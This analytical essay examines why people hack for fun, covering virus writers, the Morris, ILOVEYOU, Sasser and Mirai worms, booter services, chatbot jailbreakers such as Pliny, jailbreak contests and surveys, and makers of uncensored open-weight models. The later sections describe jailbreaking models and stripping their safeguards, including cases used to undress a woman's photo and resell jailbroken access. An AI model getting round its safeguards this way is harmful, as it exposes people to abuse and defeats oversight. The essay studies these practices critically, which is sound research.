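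Boredom explains when people do something better than it explains what they do, since a bored student could just as well take up chess. But it does seem to affect how much people do. The former virus writer wrote more when bored, and players in the money-destroying game did less damage when they had something else to do. If boredom is a large part of the cause, people may stop hacking more often because of a job, a degree or a girlfriend than because they change their minds about it.

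Belonging and status are easy to confuse because both depend on other people. Someone who wants to belong can be happy as the least skilled member of a friendly group, while someone who wants status has to be better than the others, or seem so, and may have to keep doing harder or more visible things to stay ahead. The offender who broke into the government website wanted status. Many of the isolated gamers whom the National Crime Agency describes may have wanted friends more than admiration, though the agency groups the two together as "belonging and kudos".

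We can partly check these labels against what virus writers did with their viruses. Gordon describes some who signed their viruses and used them to promote their groups, and others who left them anonymous or showed them only to their own group. Some sent theirs only to antivirus researchers, which let them prove the thing could be done but didn't expose the public to it. Others kept their viruses entirely to themselves. Someone who never shows anyone a virus can't be doing it for status, while someone who sends it to one expert probably is seeking status, but from a person who can judge the work. So at least some of the virus writers who claimed to be curious were telling the truth. Most viruses known to researchers never spread in the wild, which also fits with many virus writers lacking either the wish or the ability to cause trouble.

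### How far can we trust the answers?

Interviews reach dozens of people at best. Zone-H, an online archive of defaced websites, collects motives on a far larger scale, because attackers can report their own defacements there and choose a reason from a list that includes "just for fun." But a Georgia State University dissertation found that these answers measure motive badly, so they are a poor guide to how common fun is as a motive.

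The share of defacers who tick "just for fun" when they report their attacks to a public archive is poor evidence of how many hackers act for fun, however many thousands of attacks it covers. Ticking a box takes no thought, and nobody checks the answer. "Just for fun" is also the easiest choice for someone who has no particular reason or would prefer not to give one. A defacer who wanted to impress his friends could easily tick the same box as one who was idly curious. The archive also probably over-represents people who want status, whatever they tick, because people who report their own defacements presumably want others to see them.

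Interviews let researchers ask follow-up questions, but they reach an unrepresentative group. The National Crime Agency mostly hears from people it has caught or is about to warn. In a survey the agency publicised, 20% of children aged 10 to 16 behaved in ways that break Britain's computer misuse law. If that is roughly right, police interview only a tiny fraction of the teenagers who break it. Those they interview may be more serious offenders, or just more careless. People who boast are also easier to catch, which would make status look like a more important motive than it is.

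Gordon estimated that about 100 people were behind the viruses then in the wild and that her responses might come from around half of them. She couldn't confirm that everyone who answered had written the viruses they claimed, and she admitted that some might have wanted to discredit the study. Writing later as Ford, she acknowledged that her respondents selected themselves, but argued that the population was small enough for the findings to apply to the main groups anyway. Still, the people who answered may have been nicer than those who didn't, because virus writers who enjoyed the damage had less reason to answer a researcher's questions about the Heinz dilemma.

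The researchers' sympathies may matter too. Times Higher Education calls Taylor the hackers' "mouthpiece and defender", and Gordon got her interviews because virus writers trusted her. But she was also outspoken about the ethics of viruses, so virus writers who wanted her good opinion had a reason to tell her they disliked destructive code.

There is some evidence that virus writers adjusted what they said to suit their audience. Gordon noticed that they often seemed intent on doing as much damage as possible in their public messages, while in private the people she studied were mostly courteous and disapproved of destruction. She thought the private version was closer to the truth, and she may well have been right, since teenagers do put on a show for each other. But they can also put on a show for a sympathetic adult, and a young offender talking to the police has even more reason to mention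 curiosity before malice or money.

So it isn't surprising that curiosity and challenge rank highest in so many studies, including Madarie's survey of hackers. The agreement between Chinese students, British teenagers and virus writers from several countries is some evidence that these motives were real, because the groups had little contact with each other. But the evidence is weaker because they all had the same reason to give that answer. Hardly anyone in these interviews admits to enjoying a victim's distress, yet some internet trolls readily admit it in anonymous surveys, so the interviews are poor evidence that cruelty was rare.

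Even when a hacker answers honestly, he describes only his motives at the time. The six hackers in China all said they would not harm others, and Brian once saw a teacher's bank details and took nothing. But at least one had already harmed others when he felt that justice or revenge called for it. Frank had sold security flaws, though on principle never to individuals. Chris disapproved of people who sold control of other people's infected computers. When Xu and colleagues asked what he would do if he were out of work, needed money for rent or food, and had a buyer for a network of infected computers, he said it was "entirely possible" that he would sell.

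## How did hacking for fun end up causing serious harm?

Hobbyists could cause harm by selling infected computers, but some did enormous damage without making any money. They were exceptions, because most viruses never spread.

### Most viruses went nowhere

According to Gordon, about 3,200 viruses were known in October 1993, and people had reported 71 of them, roughly 2%, in the wild. By May 1999 the share had fallen to about 0.5%, or 150 out of 30,000.

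The 2% understates the share of viruses that their authors released, because many released viruses failed to spread. The counts came from a list that virus professionals jointly kept. Under the rules in The WildList's *PC Viruses in the Wild* (1995), a virus counted only if a participant had received a sample from a real incident and identified it. It came off the list after a year without reports. A virus that infected six computers in one office before somebody cleaned them could easily have missed the list.

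*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) explained why this was the usual result. White, Kephart and Chess worked at IBM and had spent six years recording every virus incident among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. Fewer than 10% of known viruses had ever turned up on those PCs. This figure is higher than 2% partly because it includes viruses that had since died out. In the most recent year, ten viruses caused over two thirds of the incidents. A hundred others caused the rest, and most of those appeared only once.

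In their model, an infected computer has some chance each day of infecting another one (the virus's birth rate) and some chance of being found and cleaned (its death rate). The virus can take off only if its birth rate is higher than its death rate, and even then it may disappear early by chance. Otherwise, it may reach a few machines but will eventually die out. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), an earlier IBM paper, gave this threshold as part of the reason so few viruses appeared in real incidents.

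A virus's author only partly controls how widely it spreads. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, spread well when people started their computers from floppy disks and almost vanished once they had hard disks. White and colleagues concluded that changes in machines and operating systems did the most to determine which viruses became common. So two teenagers with the same motive could release similar viruses and get very different results.

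The 2% is therefore weak evidence of what virus writers intended. Nearly all of them may have kept their viruses private, or most may have released them and failed, and Gordon knew people who did each.

Even a virus that spread could do less damage than predicted. In early 1992 the press predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe hard disks on 6 March, with estimates running into the millions. White and colleagues estimated that the virus would wipe about as many disks that day as ordinary hardware faults would.

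### The Morris worm, 1988

A worm is a program that spreads across a network by itself, without attaching to other files. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released one onto the internet, which connected about 60,000 computers at the time. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was.

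Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing, so it had to take up very little of each computer's time. He therefore made it check whether a computer already had a copy. But an administrator could keep the worm out by faking a "yes", so Morris made it copy itself anyway one time in seven.

Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. A machine contacted 70 times by other copies would pick up about ten extra copies, each of which would look for more machines. He had expected people to clear out the copies by shutting down their computers every week or two, but the copies built up far faster than that. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine rose to about ten times its normal level within an hour or so. Morris contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm. By then the worm had clogged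 the network, and the message took more than a day to get through.

In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford, who helped take the worm apart in 1988, is sceptical of anyone who claims to know why Morris released it. He found nothing in it designed to destroy data, which Morris could easily have added, but also no built-in way to stop it. Fifteen years later, Morris still hadn't publicly explained why he did it. He had also released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell, so he must have expected someone to try to trace it.

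Newspapers reported that the worm had infected 6,000 computers. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traced this figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT, a percentage somebody had apparently applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users estimated that the worm had infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers and caused losses of $100,000 to $10 million. The low end of that range must be too low, since two government laboratories together estimated their losses at $172,500, mostly in staff time.

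### ILOVEYOU, 2000

Onel de Guzman, a computer science student in Manila, belonged to an underground hacking group, but he later gave a practical motive for his virus. In the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila*, he says he couldn't afford internet access and wanted to steal other people's passwords for it. At first he sent the virus only to people in the Philippines he had talked to in chat rooms.

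In spring 2000 he added a feature that emailed the virus to everyone in a victim's address book. He called the attachment LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU because he thought many people want love. He says he sent it to someone in Singapore, went out drinking with a friend, and first heard of the chaos when his mother told him the police were hunting a hacker in Manila.

His stated aim explains the first version much better than the second. He said he wanted passwords that worked in his local area, so he had no use for victims in Singapore or London. Perhaps he was curious how far the virus would spread, or perhaps he didn't think about it. He was also speaking almost twenty years later and had good reason to make himself sound harmless. In 2000, when reporters asked whether he might have released the virus by accident, he had said only, "It is possible."

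The virus spread widely partly because so many people used the same email program. Brock (2000), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, told a US Senate subcommittee that 13 of the 20 federal agencies his office contacted had widespread infections. Most of the other seven had escaped because they used different software. One department received about three million copies of the message, and email in parts of that department was disrupted for as long as six days. The virus also overwrote picture and music files. A Norwegian photo agency lost about 4,500 photographs, according to SunWorld (2000). De Guzman probably gained very little, because the accounts meant to collect the passwords were reportedly disabled early in the attack.

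The best-known damage figure, $10 billion, came from the research firm Computer Economics. One of its analysts told Ruston (2000), in *Computer Virus Impact*, that the firm calculated that about 45 million people received the email, about half suffered significant delays, and each delay cost about $100. That comes to $2.25 billion, which roughly matches the firm's figure for the first day. The rest seems to have been a forecast for the remainder of the week. Computer Economics' *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002) later put the total at $8.75 billion.

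The BBC gives 45 million as the number of infected machines, but the analyst was counting people who had received the email, many of whom presumably never opened the attachment. Brock reported estimates from $100 million to over $10 billion and said he had no basis for judging the total.

Computer Weekly's *Revealed* attributes most of the damage to organisations cutting off their own networks to keep the virus out. De Guzman was still responsible for that damage, but he could hardly have estimated it in advance, because it depended on how victims reacted.

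### Sasser, 2004

According to DW's *Sasser Creator Charged with Computer Sabotage* (2004), Sven Jaschan, a teenager from a small town in northern Germany, told officials that he wanted to write a virus that would remove two others, Mydoom and Bagle, from infected computers. He called it Netsky and eventually developed it into Sasser, a worm that used a known flaw in Windows and made computers crash and restart.

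He admitted to investigators that he hadn't thought about the damage the worm could do, DW reported. Investigators had the impression that he wanted to be famous as a programmer, according to CBS News. The court also found that he "acted out of a need for recognition", according to Fox News' *Teen Who Made Sasser Virus Convicted*.

His story about removing other viruses is believable, because one version of Netsky did delete Bagle. But Netsky also started a feud. Jaschan put messages in it that insulted the people who wrote Bagle and Mydoom, and Bagle's writers replied with insults in new versions of their own virus. Only a handful of programmers were involved, but they were fighting on other people's computers, and Datamation reported that the feud multiplied the economic damage.

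Sasser disrupted organisations that had nothing to do with the feud. Delta cancelled several flights, and a Finnish bank closed its 130 branches as a precaution, according to DW. eWeek's *Worm Creator Sent Damage Limiting Version* reports that the worm also reached public hospitals in Hong Kong and that British coastguards had to draw up charts with pen and paper. Jaschan sent out a version of Sasser to reduce the harm but, like Morris, found that a worm was harder to get back than to release. Two years after his arrest, a version of Netsky was still the most reported virus in the world, according to techpartner.news' *Hackers work plagues PCs two years later*.

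Prosecutors could document only €130,000 of damage from Sasser, from 143 claimants. They believed the true figure was in the millions, because many victims never report their losses and companies didn't want to admit their security was weak. The documented figure is therefore almost certainly far too low, while the famous figure for ILOVEYOU may well be too high, so using them to compare the two worms would be misleading.

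### Mirai, 2016

Mirai was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that one person can command. It took over home routers, cameras and similar gadgets and used them to flood websites with traffic. It is the weakest of these cases as an example of hacking for fun. Investigators later said the three young men who wrote it had wanted an advantage in the business of hosting servers for the game Minecraft, where players may leave a server that keeps going offline.

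*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, describes how the journalist Brian Krebs exposed the operators of a booter called vDOS in September 2016. Mirai then hit his website with what was reportedly the largest attack of its kind ever recorded. On 30 September Mirai's author posted its source code on HackForums, a large hacking forum, apparently fearing arrest and wanting an excuse for having a copy. If hundreds of people have the code, finding it on one person's computer proves much less.

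Three weeks later, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company whose systems help browsers find websites. Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix became unavailable to many of their users. A person who was a minor at the time later pleaded guilty to taking part with a botnet built from Mirai's code. The intended target was PlayStation's gaming network.

There is no good estimate of the total damage. The closest figure is the $8.6 million in restitution that a court ordered one of Mirai's creators to pay for attacks on a single university, Rutgers. That figure excludes any damage other people did with the code.

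### How play turned into harm

The simplest explanation is that people misjudged how their worms would spread, and the Morris worm is the best example. Morris tried to limit his worm but got a number wrong. De Guzman and Jaschan said the results surprised them too, but neither seems to have tried hard to predict them. All three could test a worm on a few machines, but they couldn't find out how it would behave on the whole internet without releasing it.

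ILOVEYOU is the best example of harm to victims who are out of sight. De Guzman was in a bar while strangers on other continents were losing their files. *A virus is not always the product of a sick mind* (Jenkins, 1998) reports Gordon's finding that virus writers often thought of themselves as affecting machines, not people. This fits the finding that people feel less bad about killing ladybugs from further away. But de Guzman had chatted with his first victims and stolen from them anyway, so distance can't be the whole explanation. It may have affected how many people he was willing to infect more than whether he would infect anyone.

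Other people can reuse an author's code, as happened with Mirai and ILOVEYOU. Brock counted at least 14 versions of ILOVEYOU within two weeks. One posed as a virus alert and was reportedly more dangerous than the original because it could overwrite files that computers need to run. Once code is public, the original author's motive predicts very little about the harm that follows. Mirai's author seems to have published the code to protect himself, which is neither a playful nor a malicious motive, and other people then used it for their own reasons.

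Rivalry did the most harm in the Netsky feud. Jaschan wanted recognition and could get it by attacking other virus writers, but each attack required infecting more bystanders' computers.

Mirai and the booters around it are the clearest cases of hobbyist skills turning into paid work. Krebs reported that one booter, vDOS, had made its two operators more than $600,000 over two years. Someone who started by knocking a friend out of a game to annoy him could earn a living by doing the same thing for paying customers.

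Morris, de Guzman and Jaschan did not need to want a disaster to cause one. They misjudged how much harm their programs would do, but calling the results accidents is too generous, because each had decided to run a program on other people's computers without permission.

We also can't tell from these cases how common each path is, because they are famous for how badly they went. Thousands of less famous viruses never spread beyond somebody's office. The cases explain how a hobbyist could cause serious harm, but a typical hobbyist's virus caused hardly any.

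### When malware became a business

In the 1990s, hobbyists wrote most malware (viruses, worms and other harmful programs). An introduction to a 2015 reprint of Gordon's articles describes how lonely teenagers seeking brief fame gave way to organised criminal gangs and, later, to states. It offers no data, but few people would dispute the general trend.

The main reason was probably that infected computers became worth money. In 1993 a hacker could do little with a stranger's PC except annoy its owner. By the mid-2000s many people banked and shopped online, and their computers stayed connected all day. A criminal could steal their passwords, send junk email from their machines, or use the machines to knock a website offline and demand payment. He could also rent the machines to others who wanted to do the same.

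Bagle and Mydoom, the viruses that Jaschan set out to remove, were part of this change. Both let outsiders control the computers they infected, which was very useful to people who sent junk email. So the feud of 2004 was probably between people who wanted to make money and a boy who wanted recognition, and it was the boy's worm that stopped flights.

Money also changed how malware behaved. A virus writer who wanted status needed people to notice his work. According to Jenkins, virus writers saw press coverage as a triumph, and the highest accolade was for a virus to spread so widely that a company sold a product to detect it. A thief wants his work to go unnoticed. The victims of ILOVEYOU knew at once that something was wrong because their files no longer worked, but the best later viruses, according to Computer Weekly, control a computer without its owner knowing. In terms of the IBM model,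 hiding lowers a virus's death rate, so the profit motive favoured less spectacular programs that lasted longer.

Some of the customers were still attacking for fun, though. Collier and colleagues found that a booter typically charged $10 to $20 a month, which a teenager could afford, and that customers didn't need to know how it worked. They cite research on attacks of the kind that booters commonly sell, in which 89% of American victims and 98% of British ones were home users. More than half of the attacks lasted less than five minutes, which is poorly suited to extorting money from a company but long enough to make somebody lose a game. Such an attack had two motives, the customer's fun and the operator's profit.

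### Did the hobbyists become criminals?

It is more likely that professionals arrived in much larger numbers than that the hobbyists of the 1990s turned professional, though the evidence on the hobbyists' careers is thin.

Gordon thought most virus writers grew out of it, and the people who wrote the famous worms fit this pattern. Morris helped found an internet company and became a professor at MIT. Jaschan went to work for a German security firm. De Guzman was running a small phone repair stall when a journalist found him, and said he regretted the worm. Mirai's creators helped investigators identify other suspects.

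However, the names of all these people became public, which may have changed what they did next. A well-known virus writer would have found it hard to take up bank fraud without attracting attention. Anyone who moved from viruses to fraud without getting caught would be missing from this evidence, and those people may have been the most successful.

Numbers are a better reason to think that professionals outnumbered the hobbyists. Gordon thought that roughly 100 people were behind the viruses in the wild. Even if all of them had turned to crime, they could have made up only a small part of a trade in which a single booter, vDOS, had tens of thousands of registered users. Most people in that trade must have been newcomers. Some of them had presumably also started out hacking for fun, a decade later, so the two explanations partly overlap.

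Even if few hobbyists turn professional, they could do a great deal of harm, because one person's service can supply many others. A British teenager who ran a booter called Titaniumstresser used it for 594 attacks of his own, and his customers reportedly brought the total to 1.7 million.

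## Who jailbreaks chatbots, and why?

Anyone who can type a sentence can try to jailbreak a chatbot for free, whereas writing a virus took programming skill and hiring a booter cost at least a few dollars. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting screenshots of it breaking its rules, and a group of researchers asked some of them why they did it.

### The first months after ChatGPT

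For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The interviews averaged almost an hour, and the researchers invited people to share their screens and demonstrate. They stopped at 28 because the later interviews added little new.

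The interviewees had little in common with the teenagers who got into trouble with the National Crime Agency. At least 24 were men, and eight had doctorates. Their employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities. The group also included an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't men, but only four agreed to talk.

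More than half of the 28 interviewees attacked models in their own time, simply because it was fun. One man couldn't get the fight scene he wanted between Tom Bombadil and a comic-book character called Drax, so he asked for a conversation about their inner feelings instead. It ended in manly hugs, and he found it more entertaining than a fight. Like the people who watched panes of glass break, he enjoyed being surprised. Others were curious about what a model would do. One described wondering whether it would do some particular thing, then losing an hour or two to trial and error.

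Many were also worried about the harm these models might cause. One wanted to show the public that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, didn't have the technology under control. Inie and colleagues class this concern as an intrinsic motive, along with curiosity and fun, but it isn't one in the sense used here, because somebody who jailbreaks a model as a warning wants the warning to have an effect. That person would be satisfied if the flaw were fixed, whereas someone jailbreaking for fun would probably treat the fix as the next challenge.

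Work and reputation mattered too. Some interviewees jailbroke chatbots for a living, and one said he wanted someone to hire him for it. Many mentioned getting credit from others. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. Another, who used to do improvised comedy, said that publishing his results and replying to the audience was a kind of play, so it would be hard to separate his fun from his wish for an audience.

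Several of the games interviewees described had goals with no practical use, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. Other goals were more practical, such as finding ways to evade tax. Apart from the professionals, most people spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. The scene was small and friendly. One interviewee thought it consisted of at most a dozen active people on Twitter, and only one remembered being criticized for what he posted, which happened once.

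### Were they as harmless as they said?

Inie and colleagues called all this "red teaming", a term from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy to help its own side find weaknesses. Only four of the interviewees had used the term, and two had said "jailbreaking". The researchers concluded that red teaming is non-malicious.

That is probably true of these 28 people. Most of them let the researchers thank them by name, which people planning crimes rarely do. But we can learn very little from it about jailbreakers in general, because the researchers sought out people who shared their work openly. Somebody who jailbreaks a chatbot to write better scam emails has good reason to avoid posting about it or giving an interview. The researchers acknowledge that even the people they interviewed were unlikely to admit to anything illegal.

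The bigger problem is that the study defines red teaming as non-malicious. It acknowledges that people can jailbreak a model with bad intentions but excludes them from the definition, so no interview could have counted against its conclusion. Similarly, a study of lock picking that interviewed members of a lock-picking club, and defined the hobby to exclude burglars, would teach us a lot about the club but nothing about how many people who pick locks are burglars.

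Even an interviewee who did no harm himself could help others do it. One man explained to others how to attack a website that generated illustrated stories for children. He didn't attack it, but they did, and the site began producing pictures of beheadings.

### From a dozen people to 229,000

The jailbreaking scene grew quickly. Fortune (2023) found anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors jailbreaking chatbots in April 2023. One jailbreaker, Alex Albert, ran a website where visitors could add their own jailbreaks and vote on others', which gave anyone who wanted status a way to measure it. Beginners could also take part, which helped the scene grow. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants, in which people without special training managed to jailbreak models, though those who thought they knew more about it tended to do better.

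By December 2025 the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had over 229,000 users, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Most had presumably never invented a jailbreak, since joining takes one click.

Most jailbreaks from such communities don't seem to work very well. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study that tested jailbreaks collected from online communities, reports success rates of 2.8% for those from the chat service Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub, a site for sharing code. Most computer viruses failed too, but someone whose jailbreak fails loses only a few minutes, finds out at once and can try again.

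Some people on the Reddit forum used jailbreaks against real victims. The Star (2025) reported that the magazine WIRED had found users trading ways to make Google's Gemini alter the clothes in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to "remove" her clothes and put her in a bikini, and another user did. Reddit deleted the request and the image after WIRED pointed them out.

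The first user's motive is fairly clear, but the second user's is more puzzling, because he or she did a favour for a stranger and got nothing obvious in return. Perhaps the second user had the same tastes, or enjoyed showing that it could be done. If it was the latter, he or she harmed a woman for a little recognition, and might never have thought of doing so without the request. One request and one reply can't show how common this was among 229,000 users, but they are enough to show that a community can share its jailbreaks openly and still include people who use them to hurt somebody.

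Reddit banned the whole forum that December, citing a rule that usually covers interference with the site. The social network X, which has its own chatbot, Grok, announced terms that would forbid jailbreaking from January 2026. PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were already filling up with displaced Reddit users. Even before Reddit's ban, about 43% of the jailbreaks in *PrompTrend* had appeared first on Discord. So the ban may have moved the activity more than it reduced it.

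Other people jailbreak for money. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot advertised to cybercriminals. According to the security company ThreatDown, it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. It had five price tiers and appeared in Google searches. Like a booter, such a service lets customers use a technique without learning how it works, and its operator can run it for the money without finding jailbreaking interesting.

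Some people are also paid to jailbreak chatbots legally. Few companies had a formal team for attacking language models when Inie and colleagues did their interviews, but by 2026 such testing was becoming standard practice. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for it. Some were interested in how people jailbreak models in everyday use, while others were trying to fill technical or regulatory gaps. These are professionals, so their reasons are weak evidence of why anyone would do the same thing in their spare time.

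### Pliny the Prompter

One of the best-known jailbreakers goes by Pliny the Prompter or Pliny the Liberator. In May 2024, Pliny got GPT-4o to break its rules about four hours after OpenAI presented the new model, and then answered VentureBeat's questions about why.

Pliny had at least five motives for jailbreaking chatbots: defiance, rivalry, ideology, fun and pay. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," Pliny said. A new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over all the researchers and resources on the other side. Pliny also talked about "liberating" the AI, wanted people to realise that safeguards are fairly futile, and enjoyed how funny the models could be. Pliny earned some money too, from contract work that included testing models.

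Defiance is the most interesting of these motives because it depends on the safeguard in a way that curiosity about what a model can do does not. Some of Gordon's virus writers were similarly defiant. Someone like this may find a better safeguard more attractive and a model that never refuses rather dull.

Some of Pliny's recognition may also have come from the AI companies whose safeguards Pliny was defeating. Pliny said the companies had been "quite impressed", and had sent warnings but never a ban. Virus writers, by contrast, could expect insults from antivirus companies and sometimes a visit from the police.

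Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the web page for a later podcast interview, gives a more high-minded account. It describes Pliny as a leader of BT6, a group of 28 well-intentioned hackers devoted to transparency and open-source AI security, and mentions that Pliny turned down a jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic. Pliny had also talked about transparency in 2024, so Pliny's motives may not have changed. But the remark about hating to be told no is easier to believe, because it does less for the reputation of someone who works in security.

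### Playing for a useless prize

Pliny's own Discord group began with a handful of friends who set each other challenges. Organised contests do this on a larger scale, and they come closest to separating the pleasure of breaking a model from any use for its output. In HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition that Inie and colleagues describe, contestants faced ten levels with different restrictions and almost always had to make a model write "I have been PWNED", gamer slang for having lost badly. Nobody has any use for that sentence, so the contestants must have wanted to solve the puzzle, beat other people or win a prize.

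Contests are good evidence that jailbreaking can be a pastime in its own right. People who want the forbidden content have little reason to enter, so contests are poor evidence about them.

Researchers have studied the personalities of internet trolls, but apparently not those of people who enjoy jailbreaking chatbots. We therefore can't say whether jailbreakers are crueller, more easily bored or keener on risk than other people.

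### How many want the break, and how many want the content?

The best evidence on who jailbreaks chatbots, and why, comes from ordinary users. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024, then surveyed 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these regular users, 231, or about a quarter, had tried at least once to get something a chatbot had refused to give them. That would be roughly one in eleven British adults, a far larger group than Gordon's hundred or so virus writers.

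The comparison isn't quite fair, because Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking very broadly. They counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, so rewording a question and asking again would count. About two thirds of the people who had ever been refused had tried to get past the refusal. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would usually be a better description. These jailbreakers were also a more ordinary group than the interviewees of 2022. About a quarter were women, compared with 42% of all the regular users, but neither age, gender nor skill reliably predicted who would try.

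People could give more than one reason. Exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits was a reason for 129 of them, entertainment for 121 and getting specific information for 120. The paper's figures for people with only one reason don't add up, but its other totals still set some limits:

| What people wanted | Number of the 231 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information was not among their reasons | 111 | 48% |
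| Information was one of their reasons | 120 | 52% |
| Information was their only reason | between 17 and 82 | 7% to 35% |

The last row is a range because 38 people gave all three reasons and 65 gave two. The number who wanted only information is 17 if all 65 included it in their two reasons, and 82 if none of them did.

So about half of these people weren't looking for information at all, and at most about a third were looking only for that. This doesn't show that half of jailbreakers just enjoy the break, because "entertainment" could also mean enjoying what the chatbot produces. Someone who talks a chatbot into writing an obscene story may enjoy winning the argument, or may simply want to read the story. Exploring limits is closer to enjoying the break itself, and 56% gave that as a reason, though often along with others.

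People who want the content can also have harmless reasons. One person was writing a book with a gory scene that the chatbot wouldn't describe. Another said the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. The survey offered no option for wanting to hurt or cheat someone. People could write in their own reasons, but hardly anyone planning a fraud would have done so, even anonymously. The survey is therefore no better than the interviews at showing how common malice is.

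It also counts people, while harm depends more on what they do and how often. A curious person may jailbreak a chatbot once and lose interest, while a fraudster who finds it useful might do it every day. Most jailbreakers could be doing it for fun even if most jailbroken answers went to people who had a use for them. Grosse and Ebert suggest studying public collections of real conversations, such as WildChat. Those could show what people ask for and how often, but not what they do with the answers.

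## Who removes the safeguards from open-weight models, and what for?

Unlike most jailbreaks, many uncensored models are public, so researchers can count them and the accounts that published them. These counts don't show why people make the models, so the evidence on motives comes mainly from a few makers who have publicly explained their reasons.

### About a thousand makers

Most uncensored models are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. For its 2026 survey, 10a Labs searched the site for 55 terms that people use to describe such models, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and looked through everything 15 prolific makers had posted. This produced 17,727 entries. The AI model GPT-5 sorted them, rejecting 30% as irrelevant and labelling 3,471 as original uncensored models and 8,164 as repackaged copies. Most of the rest were blends of several models. The survey covers January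 2024 to early March 2026.

Nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human judgment. 10a Labs also didn't measure how often the labels were wrong or how many uncensored models the search missed, so the totals are less exact than they look.

At least 1,055 people or groups made the originals, about ten times Gordon's estimate of how many people were behind the viruses in the wild. That is still far fewer than the one in eleven British adults who had tried to get past a chatbot's refusal. The count includes only people who publish.

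61% of the makers published a single model, while 22 accounts made 31% of all the originals. From these percentages we can work out roughly how the work was divided:

| Makers | Number of makers | Original models | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published one model | about 645 | about 645 | 19% |
| Published several, but not in the top 22 | about 390 | about 1,750 | 50% |
| Top 22 accounts | 22 | about 1,075 | 31% |

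Someone might well publish one model and stop because they only wanted to know whether they could remove the safeguards, because they wanted one particular model, or because they found the work tedious. Some makers had only just started when the survey ended, so probably fewer than 61% stop at one.

The top 22 accounts averaged almost 50 models each. One account altered models from 72 families in 79 days, which sounds a bit like stamp collecting, the comparison one of Gordon's virus writers made.

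The redistributors are mostly different people from the makers. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 redistributors, and only about a quarter of the makers also redistributed. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, and they seem to have had quite different interests. One takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users. Another chose models whose descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. The third belongs to a student who probably isn't motivated by strong feelings about censorship, since uncensored models are a small fraction of the more than 26,000 the student has converted.

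### What an easy tool changed

In the 22 months before the free one-command tool appeared in November 2025, makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of makers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

The tool probably caused much of this increase. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reported that growth seemed to be slowing by August 2025, so the jump doesn't look like an old trend continuing. However, the tool accounted for only 54% of new models in early 2026. If the total was still around 338 a month, people using other methods were making about 155 a month, which is also well above the old average. Some of these people may have used the tool without mentioning it, since a fifth of all the originals had no information about how their makers had altered them.

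People who used the tool were also more likely to publish a second model, even though they had had only a few months to do so. About 49% of them had published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who retrained models by older methods. But WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story from the American broadcaster NPR, reports that the process can take a few minutes. A person who spends a few minutes on a second model isn't necessarily more committed than one who spent a week on their first.

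Output nearly quadrupled, which is some evidence about motive. Most of the newcomers probably wanted something other than difficulty, such as the model itself or the approval of people who download it. If people removed safeguards mainly for the challenge, a tool that does all the work should have made it less attractive, just as a pane of glass is less fun to watch when it breaks at the first blow. A few experts may have lost interest and moved on to harder problems, but they would be hard to spot among so many newcomers.

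More uncensored models didn't clearly lead to more use of them. 10a Labs also counted the applications that other people had built around uncensored models and shared on GitHub. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the increase began before the tool existed and coincided with improvements to a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. One family of models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because that program offers it by default. Being able to run a model easily seems to have mattered more to the people building applications than having thousands to choose from.

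### Why the totals disagree

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by July 2025. 10a Labs found 3,471, less than a third as many, although it collected data for eight months longer.

Most of the difference comes from the 8,647 compressed versions of other models that Lin and colleagues included. Without them, their total falls to about 2,950. They also counted any model that lacked effective safeguards, whether or not somebody had removed them. Their list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral released without safeguards, and older models such as GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which predate ChatGPT. Nobody removed safeguards from these models, so they can't help explain why people do it.

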